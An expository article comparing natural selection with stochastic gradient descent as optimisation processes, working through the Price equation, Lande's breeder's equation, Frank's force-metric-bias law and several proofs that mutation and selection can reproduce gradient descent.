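# Selection in stochastic gradient descent and in biological evolution: how the two compare as optimisation processes

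## What selection means in evolution and in gradient descent

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits become more or less common in a population because organisms with different traits leave different numbers of descendants. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems. It adjusts a network's internal numbers, called weights, a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on examples. Both processes build complicated working structures through many small changes, without anyone having to specify the finished design, so researchers often apply results about one to the other. Whether this is justified depends on what happens in a single step of each process.

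### One generation of natural selection

The usual statement of what natural selection requires comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Individuals in a population must differ in their traits, the differences must affect survival and reproduction, and the advantage must be heritable, meaning that parents who contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring who do the same. Lewontin argued in *The Units of Selection* (1970) that a population will evolve while these conditions hold, whatever the physical mechanism of inheritance.

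Take a dish that can hold 100 bacteria. Twenty of them carry a genetic variant that gives them, on average, 10 per cent more surviving offspring than the other eighty. Biologists call expected reproductive success fitness, and they write the relative advantage of a variant as a selection coefficient, here s = 0.1. If p is the share of carriers, the expected change in p over one generation is

Δp = sp(1 − p) / (1 + sp),

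a standard result that Arthur (2026) uses in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*. With p = 0.2 it comes to about 0.016, so the next generation should contain between 21 and 22 carriers.

In practice, the number of carriers may well be 17 or 26. If the hundred survivors are drawn at random from all the offspring, that number will typically miss its expected value by about four, more than twice the change that selection produces. This random component is genetic drift, and it shrinks as the population grows. Among a million bacteria, the expected gain is still 1.6 percentage points, but the typical random error falls to about 0.04 points. Drift, selection or both may eventually eliminate a variant or carry it to fixation, meaning that it has replaced every alternative.

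New variants come from mutation, chiefly errors in copying DNA. Levins and Lewontin (1983) explain in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* that mutations are random in the sense that their causes operate without regard to what the organism needs. In sexual species, recombination also creates variety by reshuffling the parents' gene variants in their offspring. Darwin illustrated selection with a wolf whose long legs help it catch prey. If such a wolf mates with one that has a keener nose, some of their cubs may inherit both advantages. In a strictly asexual species, both mutations would have to occur in the same line of descent.

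### One step of gradient descent

Now take a network with only two weights. It multiplies its input by the first weight, 0.5, and multiplies the result by the second, 1. SGD begins a step by drawing a batch, a random sample of training examples. Suppose the batch holds one example, with input 2 and desired output 3. The network outputs 1. The loss, which training is meant to reduce, measures the error in this output. If we use squared error, the loss is (1 − 3)² = 4.

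Backpropagation then works backwards from the loss to find how it would change with each weight. Raising the output slightly would lower the loss at a rate of 4 per unit. The second weight acts on an intermediate value of 1, so the slope of the loss with respect to that weight is −4. The first weight acts on an input of 2, and its effect then passes through the second weight, which gives a slope of −8. These two slopes form the gradient. SGD multiplies them by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the results from the weights. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weights become 0.58 and 1.04, the output rises to about 1.21 and the loss falls to about 3.2. The process then repeats with the next batch. Even in a large model with billions of weights, a single backward pass computes the slope for every weight.

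A different batch would have produced a different step. Suppose the training data also contain an example with input 1 and desired output 0. At the original weights its slopes are +1 and +0.5, so a step based on that example alone would have lowered both weights. The average slopes over the two examples are −3.5 and −1.75. The first example's slopes have the same signs as these averages but are larger in magnitude, while the second's have the opposite signs. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) describes the gradient from a batch as the true gradient plus sampling noise.

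Batch noise and drift are both sampling errors that shrink as the sample grows. Drift arises because a finite number of organisms reproduce, whereas batch noise arises because a finite number of examples represent the whole task.

### Selection pressure in each process

A selection pressure is the tendency of evolution to make a trait more or less common because of its effect on fitness, or of gradient descent to make a trait stronger or weaker because of its effect on loss.

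In the dish, selection pressure changes how common a variant is. The population can evolve without any bacterium changing during its life. Selection has no effect when none or all of the bacteria carry the variant, because the factor p(1 − p) in the formula is then zero. Selection therefore cannot favour a trait, however useful, until some organism has it.

SGD has one set of weights and no rival copies, so nothing in it can become more common. The equivalent of selection pressure on a trait is the way the gradient changes what the weights compute. In the two-weight network, the factor by which the whole network multiplies its input rose from 0.5 to about 0.6 in one step. No single weight stores that factor. The step increased it because a larger factor would have reduced the error on that batch. A circuit is a part of a large network that carries out some identifiable computation. If strengthening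 a circuit slightly would lower the loss, the gradient tends to strengthen it. The loss depends on the network's outputs, but the update changes its weights. Similarly, selection acts on an organism's visible traits while the lasting change occurs in its genes, as the biological overview in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes.

### Whether SGD is selection at all

Some of the disagreement on this point is about what "selection" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, philosophers use the term in a "focused" sense, for the sorting of variants alone, and in a "capacious" sense, for the full cycle of variation, inheritance and reproduction. Arthur's *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* uses a wider definition than either, which requires neither a population nor reproduction. A system undergoes cumulative selection if its features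 vary randomly, some of its states persist longer than others, and the persistence of each state resembles that of recent ones.

Arthur's central example is a combination lock with 23 lettered wheels. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second should expect to wait about 10²⁵ years for a particular phrase to come up whole. If each correct letter stays in place once it turns up, about ten minutes is enough. Accumulation produces an improbable result even though there is only ever one lock.

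Arthur then applies Lewontin's conditions to SGD. The updates make the weights vary. Gradients are smaller near a good solution, so weights there persist longer than weights far from one. A small learning rate keeps each state close to the last. Arthur anticipates the objection that the gradient directs the variation, and answers that selective breeding is also directed and still satisfies the conditions.

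The comparison with breeding doesn't quite meet the objection, because a breeder picks among animals that already differ, whereas SGD computes the direction of change before anything has varied. If training used the full data set at every step, the randomness would disappear and Arthur's first condition would fail, but the loss would still go down. Frank thinks batch noise is useful for getting out of local minima, where every small step increases the loss. That may well be right, but the noise would still be helping the search rather than producing the improvements. Persistence is also a doubtful stand-in for quality, because on a flat stretch of high loss the gradient almost vanishes and the weights stay where they are even though the network performs badly.

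The forum post *Optimisation* lists gradient descent on Atari games as a selective process, alongside bacteria developing antibiotic resistance. A commenter objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, no acceptance or rejection, and no real competition. Another replied that every possible small step could be regarded as a candidate, with the local slope determining which one is chosen. This description is coherent, but SGD never tries the other steps.

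Competition is the least important of the missing ingredients. Lewontin pointed out that two bacterial strains growing in more nutrient broth than they can use undergo natural selection if one divides faster, although neither deprives the other of anything. But his conditions do require the two strains to exist side by side, and the critics' objection is strong on this point. Levins and Lewontin called change of this kind variational, meaning that the proportions of different types shift while the individuals stay as they are. They contrasted it with transformational change, in which each element itself changes, as in Lamarck's theory that giraffes stretched their necks and passed on the result. By that test SGD is transformational, though an odd case, since Levins and Lewontin thought of transformational change as an unfolding driven from within, and SGD is driven by data from outside. Nicholson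 (2025), in *Population Thinking and the Uniqueness of Biological Entities*, recalls the biologist Ernst Mayr's view that in a population only the individual variants are real and the average is an abstraction, but a training run has no variants to average over.

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, defines selection differently, as any process that tries an option, gets feedback on it and tries again, with only the final output mattering. *Selection vs Control* places SGD "solidly" in this category and contrasts it with a guided missile, which gets only one flight. *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training* (2025) argues that the space of possible weights is far too large for sampling to find good ones, so it supports learning by gradient descent but not search. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, suggest that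 a network's random starting weights supply a pool of patterns, and that gradient descent amplifies the useful ones. On their account this happens only once, because nothing regenerates the variation. If they are right, SGD fails Arthur's test, which expressly excludes processes that filter a fixed stock, such as a series of ever finer sieves.

Grimmer (2026) proves in *Direct From Darwin* that SGD faithfully simulates asexual evolution when one adds noise of a particular form, related to the mutation rate and to changes in the population's variance. The weights then represent a sub-population, and its variance acts as the learning rate. Because the result depends on this added noise, it doesn't show that an ordinary training run contains competing variants.

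Almost everyone in this dispute agrees about what SGD does to the weights. "Selection pressure" is a clear enough term for it, and *Evolution-Inspired Sample Competition for Deep Neural Network Optimization* (2026) applies the term to the gradient while criticising standard training for lacking competition between individuals. But the term can bring in assumptions from biology, so a conclusion that depends on variants existing side by side needs a separate argument before anyone applies it to a single training run.

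### A table of counterparts

| Evolution | SGD | How well they correspond |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Loss | Well, with the sign reversed |
| Mutation | Weight update | Partly: mutation is blind to benefit, while the update follows the gradient |
| Drift | Batch noise | Partly: one comes from sampling organisms, the other from sampling examples |
| Variance within the population | Learning rate | Exactly in Grimmer's asexual model, loosely elsewhere |
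| Recombination | Nothing within a single run | No counterpart |
| Fixation | Nothing within a single run | No counterpart, since there are no rival variants to replace |
| Genome | The weights, or else the architecture, starting values and reward function | **Contested** |

The last row is the most problematic. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman pairs the genome with the weights because evolution slowly compressed ancestral experience into DNA, much as training compresses an enormous quantity of text into weights. In this analogy, human learning corresponds to in-context learning, a trained model's ability to pick up a task from the text in its input while its weights stay fixed. Buckman concedes that large language models already have more parameters than the size of human DNA would suggest, so the weights may hold more information than a genome does.

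Steven Byrnes, answering a question in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), instead compares SGD to the learning a brain does after birth. In his view, evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm that runs within a lifetime, by searching over things like the brain's architecture and its reward function, which defines what counts as success for the learner. Byrnes notes that another school, including Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, gives learning within a lifetime a smaller role.

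The right pairing depends on which property of the genome matters to the argument. Weights are a reasonable counterpart if the argument is about the slow accumulation of information over a very long history, but a poor one if it is about genes affecting adult behaviour only indirectly. A network computes its outputs directly from its weights, but Levins and Lewontin insist that an organism does not compute itself from its DNA, because environment and chance affect development at every moment.

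### What to ask before applying a result

The order of these questions matters, because the answer to the first settles which two processes are under comparison.

1. **What stands for the genome?** If it is the architecture and reward function, the counterpart of evolution is whatever process chose those, and SGD is the counterpart of learning within a lifetime.
2. **Does the result need several variants to exist at once?** Results about fixation or recombination do. They may still apply to a developer choosing among many trained models, but a single run gives them nothing to act on.
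3. **Does it rely on variation being blind?** A trait may be missing from a species because the right mutation never occurred. That explanation does not carry over to SGD, which computes a slope for every weight at every step.
4. **How large is the push compared with the noise?** In the dish of 100 bacteria, drift swamped a 10 per cent advantage. A result from a very large population may fail in a small one, and likewise for training with large and small batches.
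5. **Does the target stay still?** Levins and Lewontin stress that organisms alter the environments that select them. Training on a fixed data set has no such feedback. Reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and receives rewards, often does, because the model's own behaviour affects what it learns from next.

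## Writing both processes as one equation of change

A population and a training run are easier to compare in the same notation. The usual starting point is an equation George Price published in 1970. It splits the change in the average value of a trait in a population into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else.

### The Price equation

The derivation in Gardner's *Price's equation made clear* (2020) only requires keeping track of shares and averages. Parent i makes up a share qᵢ of the population and has trait value zᵢ, so the average trait z̄ is the sum of qᵢzᵢ over all parents. In the next generation, the offspring of parent i make up a share qᵢ′ and have an average trait value of zᵢ + Δzᵢ. The parent's fitness wᵢ is qᵢ′/qᵢ, the factor by which its share changes. Average fitness is one because the new shares must add up to one.

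The new average trait is the sum of qᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ). Subtracting the old average gives

Δz̄ = (Σqᵢwᵢzᵢ − Σqᵢzᵢ) + ΣqᵢwᵢΔzᵢ.

Since average fitness is one, the bracket is the covariance of fitness and trait, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. The last sum is an average over parents, E, of fitness times the difference between parent and offspring. So

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

The covariance is the selection term, and the average is the transmission term.

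In the earlier dish of bacteria, 20 per cent carry a variant that gives them a 10 per cent advantage. If each carrier has a trait value of 1 and every other bacterium has 0, the average trait is the share of carriers. A carrier's fitness relative to the average is 1.1/1.02, or about 1.078. The selection term is 0.2 × 1.078 − 0.2, which is the gain of 0.016 found earlier. If copying errors also destroyed the variant in 1 per cent of the carriers' offspring, the transmission term would subtract about 0.002.

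### From covariance to slope, and from slope to gradient

Price also showed that the selection term is a slope multiplied by a variance:

Cov(w, z) = β Var(z),

where β is the slope of the straight line that best fits fitness against the trait. In the dish the slope is about 0.098 and the variance is 0.16. That variance is the factor p(1 − p) in the formula for Δp. The line need not fit well. Gardner points out that fitness can depend on a trait in any way at all, and the slope of the best line times the variance still gives the exact effect of selection.

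This slope is measured across a whole population, whereas a gradient is measured at a single point, but the two are nearly equal when the population's trait values are close together. Suppose fitness is proportional to the cube of a trait, and half the population has the value 1 − d and half has 1 + d. With d = 1, the slope of relative fitness is 1. With d = 0.1 it is 2.92, and as d shrinks further it approaches 3, which is the gradient of log fitness at the average trait. The logarithm appears because Price's equation uses relative fitness, and a small change in the logarithm of a number approximately equals the proportional change in the number.

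Frank uses this limit to go from populations to single sets of weights. But the variance in the example is d², so the population moves by about 0.03 when d = 0.1 and stops moving when d reaches zero. Some other number then has to set the size of the step, and in SGD that number is the learning rate.

### Lande's equation

Selection among parents changes the offspring only to the extent that parents pass the trait on. *Response to Natural Selection on a Quantitative Character* (Rogers, 2023) starts from the livestock breeders' rule that the response equals heritability times the difference in mean trait value between the selected parents and the whole population. That difference is the covariance of fitness and trait. Heritability is the additive genetic variance, the part of the variation that parents reliably pass on, divided by the total variance. Because the covariance equals the total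 variance times β, the slope of the regression of fitness on the trait, the total variance cancels and the response is the additive genetic variance times β.

For several traits at once, the equation becomes

Δz̄ = Gβ.

G is a matrix with each trait's genetic variance on the diagonal and the genetic covariances between traits off it. β, the selection gradient, lists the slope of fitness on each trait with the other measured traits held constant. Russell Lande published the equation in 1979, and Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, set out how to measure β. If the traits are normally distributed, β equals the gradient of log mean fitness with respect to the average traits, which gives the usual form:

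Δz̄ = G∇ln W̄.

As Grimmer notes, this holds for a normal population of any width. Mean fitness, W̄, is an average over all the organisms, so the gradient is that of a landscape smoothed by the population's spread. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (Vanchurin, 2026) derives the same form by assuming small variance and approximating fitness near the average trait with a straight line.

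### Two traits, worked through

Suppose two traits have genetic variances of 0.04 and 0.01 and no covariance, and the selection gradient is (0.5, 0.5). Each trait's average changes by its variance times its slope, so the averages change by (0.02, 0.005). The first changes four times as much as the second, although selection on both traits is equally strong. SGD with a learning rate of 0.02, on two weights with the same slopes of performance, would change both weights by 0.01.

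Now let the variances be 0.04 and 0.02, with a covariance of 0.02, and let the gradient be (0.5, 0). The first trait moves by 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02. The second moves by 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, although it makes no difference to fitness. Organisms with more of the first trait tend to carry genes for more of the second, so selection on one brings the other along. Biologists call this a correlated response. Plain SGD would move the first weight by 0.01 and leave the second exactly where it was. (Training can still alter behaviours that nobody trained, because one weight serves many behaviours, but that is a different route.)

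Correlation between traits can even hide the direction of selection. Holsinger (2017), in *Selection on multiple characters*, describes measurements of 94 bugs collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, 39 of them still alive. Survivors had, if anything, slightly smaller thoraxes than the group as a whole. Yet among bugs alike in the other measurements, those with larger thoraxes were more likely to survive, with a slope of +0.58 in units of standard deviation. The discrepancy comes mostly from the wings. Selection strongly favoured short wings, with a slope of −0.74, and the correlation between wing and thorax was 0.71. Multiplying these gives an indirect effect of about −0.53 on the thorax, which almost cancels the direct effect. The other two measurements account for the remaining difference.

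That was selection within one generation, without inheritance. For selection over many generations, Holsinger describes Stevan Arnold's work on garter snakes in California, where inland populations have on average 16 more body vertebrae and about 10 more tail vertebrae than coastal ones. Arnold estimated G by comparing mothers with their offspring, then used Lande's equation to calculate the total selection needed to produce the difference. He estimated that 49 per cent of the difference in the tail came from selection on the body. The calculation assumes that G stayed constant and that selection, not drift, produced the difference, and neither assumption is safe over so long a time.

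### Frank's law

Frank extends the Price equation into a general formula for learning and selection:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

Here θ is a list of traits or weights. The force f is the slope of performance with respect to each of them, and the metric M is a matrix that rescales the force and may change its direction. The bias b is any further systematic change, and the noise ξ averages to zero. For a population, Mf is Price's selection term and b is the transmission term. Frank adds the noise to these two terms.

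The training methods he places in the scheme include momentum, Adam and Newton's method. Momentum keeps a running average of past gradients and moves the weights partly in that direction. Adam, a widely used variant of SGD, adds a separate step size for each weight, which shrinks where recent gradients have been large or erratic. Newton's method uses the curvature of the loss to estimate where the slope will reach zero and moves the weights there.

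| Process | Metric | Force | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Covariance matrix of the traits | Slopes of fitness on the traits | Systematic differences between parents and offspring | Drift |
| SGD | One learning rate for all weights | Gradient | None | Batch noise |
| Momentum | One learning rate for all weights | Gradient | Push from past gradients | Batch noise |
| Adam | A separate rate for each weight | Gradient | Push from past gradients, rescaled in the same way | Batch noise |
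| Newton's method | Inverse of the curvature | Gradient | None | None |

In the first row, Frank uses the covariance of the traits themselves. Lande's G is smaller because it leaves out variation that offspring do not inherit. In the Price equation, the selection term is the full change in the parents' mean traits, and the transmission term subtracts the non-genetic part.

Vanchurin sorts the algorithms by how their metric depends on the noise in the gradient. SGD's metric does not depend on the noise, while Adam scales its steps by roughly the inverse square root of the noise variance. To find out where evolution fits in this classification, biologists would have to measure the corresponding noise in natural populations, which Vanchurin says nobody has done directly.

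### Variation as a learning rate

The metric column shows why heritable variation resembles a learning rate. Both convert a slope into a distance. SGD uses the same rate in every direction, whereas a population has a separate rate for each independent direction of variation. A population doesn't move in a direction where it has no heritable variation, however steep the slope.

If a learning rate is too high, each step jumps over the minimum and may land further away than it started. The same can happen in Lande's equation when genetic variance is too large. Ridenhour (2026), in *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation*, proves that a fitness peak is stable if the genetic variance in every direction stays below 2/L, where L is a bound on how sharply log mean fitness curves near the peak. In the simplest case, a single trait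 on a parabolic peak, the outcome depends on variance times curvature. If this product is below 1, the average trait value climbs steadily to the peak. Between 1 and 2, it overshoots back and forth by less each time, and above 2 it overshoots by more each time. In an example with two peaks, Ridenhour sets the largest variance at four times the limit, and the population jumps across the valley and settles on the other peak.

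It is unclear how often populations could overshoot in nature. Suppose a trait is normally distributed with total variance V, and fitness falls away from its optimum in a bell curve of variance ω². Log mean fitness then has a curvature of 1/(V + ω²). Genetic variance can't exceed V, so its product with the curvature is always below 1 and the population never overshoots. The variation that lets a population take long steps also flattens the peak, because it averages fitness over a wider range of trait values. A learning rate has no similar limit, since an engineer can raise it without changing the loss function.

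Selection also uses up its own step size. As the better variants take over, variation shrinks in the direction of strongest selection, and Frank observes that mutation may need a long time to restore it. This loss of variation has a surprising effect, which Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, work out for normal populations. After selection has acted for a time t, the average has moved by

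(Σ⁻¹/t + C)⁻¹ ∇f,

where Σ is the initial covariance matrix, ∇f the gradient of growth rate at the starting point and C the curvature there. Take a single trait with a variance of 0.04 and a curvature of 100. After one unit of time the average has moved by 0.008 times the gradient, and after ten units by nearly 0.0098 times. Newton's method would move it by 0.01 times. Prolonged selection on a fixed stock of variants thus approximates a Newton step, without anything having calculated a second derivative. The approximation eventually fails, because strong selection leaves too few variants for the population to remain normal.

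### The replicator equation and the natural gradient

Lande's equation follows average traits. The replicator equation follows the shares of the competing types themselves. If type i has share pᵢ and growth rate fᵢ, and F is the average growth rate, then

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(fᵢ − F).

This becomes a gradient if we change how we measure distance, even though the push on each type depends on how common it already is. We define the squared size of a small change in shares as Σ(dpᵢ)²/pᵢ, which statisticians call the Fisher information metric. Raising a type from 1 to 2 per cent then counts as a much bigger change than raising it from 50 to 51.

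The change that gives the greatest gain in mean fitness for its size maximises Σfᵢdpᵢ − ½Σ(dpᵢ)²/pᵢ, subject to the changes in share adding up to zero. The solution is dpᵢ = pᵢ(fᵢ − λ), where λ is the same for every type, and the changes add up to zero only if λ = F. So the replicator equation is steepest ascent under this metric, which machine-learning researchers call the natural gradient. Otwinowski and LaMont show that for a normal population the same rule moves the average by the covariance matrix times the gradient of mean fitness, which is again Lande's equation.

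Ordinary steepest ascent on the shares would increase the fittest type's share even if that share were zero. The natural gradient, like natural selection, does not increase the share of a type with no members.

According to a theorem in *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (2009), the replicator equation is a gradient of this kind provided that the growth rates are the slopes of a single function of the shares. Fixed growth rates meet this condition, but those of types that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, do not. The shares in such a population can cycle without climbing any function.

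Engineers can use a natural gradient to train a network, but they have to choose the probability distribution that defines the metric, whereas a population already has one. Plain SGD uses neither a natural gradient nor such a distribution, and measures distance by the raw size of the changes to the weights.

### What the shared form proves

The law proves little on its own. Frank says it is "not an empirical hypothesis", and an example shows why. Suppose the gradient is (0.5, 0.5), the learning rate is 0.02 and the weights move by (−0.03, 0.07). The force and metric account for (0.01, 0.01), so we enter the remaining (−0.04, 0.06) as bias, and the law fits perfectly. It would fit any other step just as well, including one that made performance worse. So the fact that two processes both fit the law is no evidence that they will find similar solutions.

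Grimmer objects that the law is "taxonomic rather than generative". It sorts an algorithm's parts into four categories, but it doesn't identify a fitness landscape or a mode of reproduction that could produce the algorithm, or show which algorithms could faithfully represent evolution. Adam, for example, fits Frank's scheme unmodified, but according to Grimmer its momentum term must be changed before it can simulate an evolving population. Grimmer also objects that Frank simply adds the noise term, when drift should follow from how organisms reproduce. These objections seem right, and Grimmer's own derivation is an attempt to supply the missing mechanism for asexual populations.

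The Price equation has drawn a similar complaint. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer's joke that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to hear exactly this, and that the equation is valuable for defining selection, not for predicting it. That is a fair defence, but it doesn't help anyone predict what a training run will do from what a population did.

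The common notation obscures the force more than any other term. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, simulates a population in which fitness depends only on the square of a genetic score, so the true linear effect is zero. Fitting a straight line gives a slope of 0.984. The Price equation holds exactly with that slope, but the slope is not the linear effect of the score and would change if the parents had a different mix of scores. Unmeasured traits are a further problem, because Lande's equation separates direct from indirect selection only among the traits in the data (Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows, 2014). If the researchers on Lake Michigan had not measured wings, they would have found little sign of selection for larger thoraxes.

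Backpropagation does not have this problem, because it works through a computation in which every step is known. Each weight's slope is therefore the actual effect of a tiny change in that weight on the batch's loss. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) argues that backpropagation and the Price equation both rest on the chain rule, the rule of calculus for tracing a change through a series of dependent quantities. But it also says that the split of a population's change only describes that change until someone adds assumptions about cause. The network's known structure supplies those assumptions in SGD, whereas a biologist studying a wild population has to defend them.

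Lande's equation is easier to test than the general law, because researchers can estimate G from relatives and β from survival, then check whether the prediction holds. But it covers only one generation at a time, and predicting further requires knowing how the whole distribution of traits changes. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* explains that this is easy with two types, where the average determines the rest of the distribution, and that for a continuous trait one can assume a normal distribution. In the two-trait example, calculating SGD's second step requires only the gradient at the new weights, while calculating the population's second step also requires a new G, because the first round of selection has changed the variation on which the next one acts.

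## Checking whether selection reduces to gradient descent in a given case

Several proofs show that natural selection can carry out gradient descent, even though mutations contain no information about the slope. Writing both processes in one notation does not establish this. The proofs use different models of evolution, and some match only the average direction of an SGD step, while others also match its length or randomness.

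### How blind mutations can follow a slope

Suppose an organism's genome is a list of continuous numbers, like a network's weights. The organism splits into an exact copy and a mutant, and only one of the two survives. The mutant's chance of survival rises with its fitness advantage over the copy. Mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction.

For every mutation that goes partly uphill and partly to the left, an equally likely one goes just as far uphill and just as far to the right. For tiny mutations, only the uphill part affects fitness, so both have the same chance of survival and their sideways parts cancel on average. The uphill and downhill parts don't cancel, because uphill mutants survive more often. The average surviving mutation therefore points exactly along the gradient.

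This argument, which AI safety researchers have debated online, holds for any survival rule that favours the fitter of the two. It extends to a whole population if mutations are so rare that each one takes over or dies out before the next appears. The chance of survival then becomes the chance of fixation. A further version, which has only been sketched, allows many mutations at once, provided that recombination eventually mixes the entire population and the mutations are too small to alter one another's advantage. Each mutation then spreads or disappears according to its own advantage, and the sum of those that spread again points along the gradient on average.

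What the argument can't give is the length of the step, which depends on the exact survival rule.

### A rule that also fixes the step length

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, mutate a single network by adding an independent, normally distributed random number to every weight, then compare the loss before and after. If the loss has not risen, they keep the mutation. If it has risen by ΔU, they keep the mutation with probability e^(−βΔU) and otherwise restore the old weights. This selection rule is the Metropolis rule, which physicists use to simulate particles at a given temperature. A large β corresponds to a low temperature, at which harmful mutations are rarely kept.

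The derivation is short for one weight. Let the slope of the loss be g, and let the mutations ε have variance σ². Mutations that lower the loss always survive. A small one that raises it survives with probability of about 1 − βgε. If every mutation survived, the average change would be zero, so the average moves only because some harmful mutations are missing. Harmful mutations account for half the variance, and the missing ones therefore shift the average by

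−(βσ²/2)g.

With many weights, g is the gradient with respect to all of them, and the process is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random noise of equal strength in every direction.

With β = 10, σ = 0.001 and a slope of 2, the average step is 0.00001, while the noise in a single step is typically about 0.001, or 100 times larger. But the total of the average steps grows in proportion to the number of trials, while the accumulated noise grows only in proportion to its square root. If the slope stays the same, the two are equal after about 10,000 trials, at roughly 0.1 each, and the slope contributes more than the noise after that.

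If β is infinite, no harmful mutation survives, and the formula changes so that the average step is about 0.4σ long whatever the slope. Ordinary gradient descent, by contrast, would take a step a hundred times longer on a slope of 10 than on a slope of 0.1. Whitelam and colleagues identify the infinite-β case with clipped gradient descent, a variant that limits how far a steep slope can move the weights.

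Whitelam and colleagues tested the infinite-β case on two networks learning a sine curve. The first had 90 weights. Individual runs scattered around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs approximately followed it, with some discrepancy in the largest weights. The second had eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, and averaging 100 runs gave almost the same network as gradient descent. With β = 1,000, single runs on another small network looked little like gradient descent, but their average still resembled it. The match eventually broke down as mutations grew larger. Whitelam and colleagues distinguish mutation sizes at which the network still learns, but not by gradient descent, from those too large for it to learn in any practical time.

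Much of this agreement is between gradient descent and an average over runs, which no single run follows. The average also represents the runs well only while they stay close together. If half of them enter one valley of the loss and half enter another, their average weights may lie on the ridge between, where the slope describes neither group. The comparison also used gradient descent on the complete training set, without batches, so the result applies to gradient descent with noise but not yet to SGD.

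### Scoring mutants on the same batch

Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, do include the batch. They start from the Gillespie–Orr model, in which a population adapts by one mutation at a time. The model assumes that each organism has a single copy of its genome, that selection is strong (population size times a typical selection coefficient is far above 1), and that mutation is rare (population size times the mutation rate per site is below 1). A new mutation therefore has time to spread through the whole population before another competes with it.

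They turn this into an algorithm that tries N random changes to the weights, scores each separately and keeps the best. Their theorem covers the case where all N candidates are scored on the same batch that SGD would have used. Within a small enough distance of the current weights, the loss is almost linear, so the lowest point within reach lies directly down the slope. As N grows, the best candidate gets closer to that point, and in the limit the algorithm takes the same step as SGD on that batch. It therefore reproduces SGD's batch noise as well as its average direction.

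The proof assumes that the distance the search can cover equals the length of the SGD step. That length changes with the slope, and nothing in the biology would adjust the size of mutations to match. The proof also departs from the Gillespie–Orr model by keeping the best candidate. In that model, a beneficial mutation's chance of being the next to take over is proportional to its advantage, so the best one available often loses to a lesser one. By the symmetry argument above, the average step in that model would still follow the gradient, but individual steps would stay scattered however many candidates there were.

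Kucharavy and colleagues tested the algorithm on a network of 9,854 parameters that learned to recognise handwritten digits. With 20 candidates per step and settings copied from SGD, it passed 60 per cent accuracy after 800 steps. Twenty candidates is far from the theorem's limit, since the best of 20 random directions in 9,854 dimensions is still almost at right angles to the gradient. The experiment is therefore evidence that the algorithm can learn, but not that it took the same steps as SGD. They respond that SGD's own steps also vary in direction. Steps computed from different batches of four digits were most often about 80 degrees apart, and many different directions may therefore be good enough.

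### Following one lineage through a large population

Grimmer starts from a whole asexual population with continuous genotypes. In each generation, selection multiplies the number of organisms with each genotype by that genotype's fitness. Blind mutation then spreads the offspring around their parents in a normal distribution with the same variance μ² in every direction.

Lineages in such a population never exchange genes, and Grimmer assumes that an organism's fitness does not depend on which others are present. We can therefore divide the population into groups, follow each one separately, and add them up in proportion to their growth. The total is exact however we draw the groups. Grimmer chooses groups that are normally distributed and narrow compared with the scale on which the slope of log fitness changes. As in Lande's equation, the average genotype of such a group moves by the group's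 variance times the slope of log fitness, while mutation adds μ² to the variance.

Suppose one organism founds a lineage, the slope is 1, and mutation adds μ² = 0.01 to the variance each generation. In the first generation the average doesn't move, because there is no variation to select from, but mutation raises the variance to 0.01. In the second generation the average moves by 0.01 and the variance rises to 0.02. In the third the average moves by 0.02. It keeps accelerating until the variance is too large for the approximation to hold.

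Grimmer's solution is to follow only part of it. Suppose the variance has reached 0.06. A normal distribution of this width is also a mixture of narrower ones, each with variance 0.05, whose centres vary with variance 0.01. If we pick one of these at random and follow it, the variance falls to 0.05 and the average jumps by a random amount. The jump is the genetic drift in Grimmer's model, and its variance equals the variance given up. If the group's variance is V in one generation and V′ in the next, the drift must have variance

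W = μ²I − (V′ − V),

where I is the identity matrix, which gives mutation equal strength in every direction. Grimmer calls this the noise relation.

V acts as the learning rate, so the relation connects the learning rate to the noise. Keeping the learning rate at 0.05 requires noise with a variance of 0.01, and lowering it to 0.04 in the next generation requires a variance of 0.02. The learning rate can rise to at most 0.06 in that generation, because the noise variance can't be negative. In this model, then, the learning rate can grow only as fast as mutation supplies new variation.

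The environment corresponds to the batch in SGD. Fitness may differ from one generation to the next, so each generation follows a slightly different gradient, just as each SGD step uses a different batch. Drift adds further randomness, so the theorem covers SGD only with added noise.

Adam needs a larger change because of its momentum. If earlier gradients all pointed along the first weight and the current one points only along the second, Adam still moves both weights. A population wouldn't move systematically along the first, since selection there has stopped. Grimmer's version of Adam treats the earlier direction as one in which the lineage has extra variation. If the current gradient points partly that way, the extra variation amplifies the movement. If the two directions are at right angles, as in this example when both weights are scaled equally, the momentum has no effect. The scaling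 of each weight must also rely on earlier gradients alone, because the modeller has to choose the shape of a group before knowing where it will land. Both the altered and the original Adam succeeded on a standard test with a narrow, curving ridge, while plain gradient ascent with noise had to take such small steps that it mostly wandered at random.

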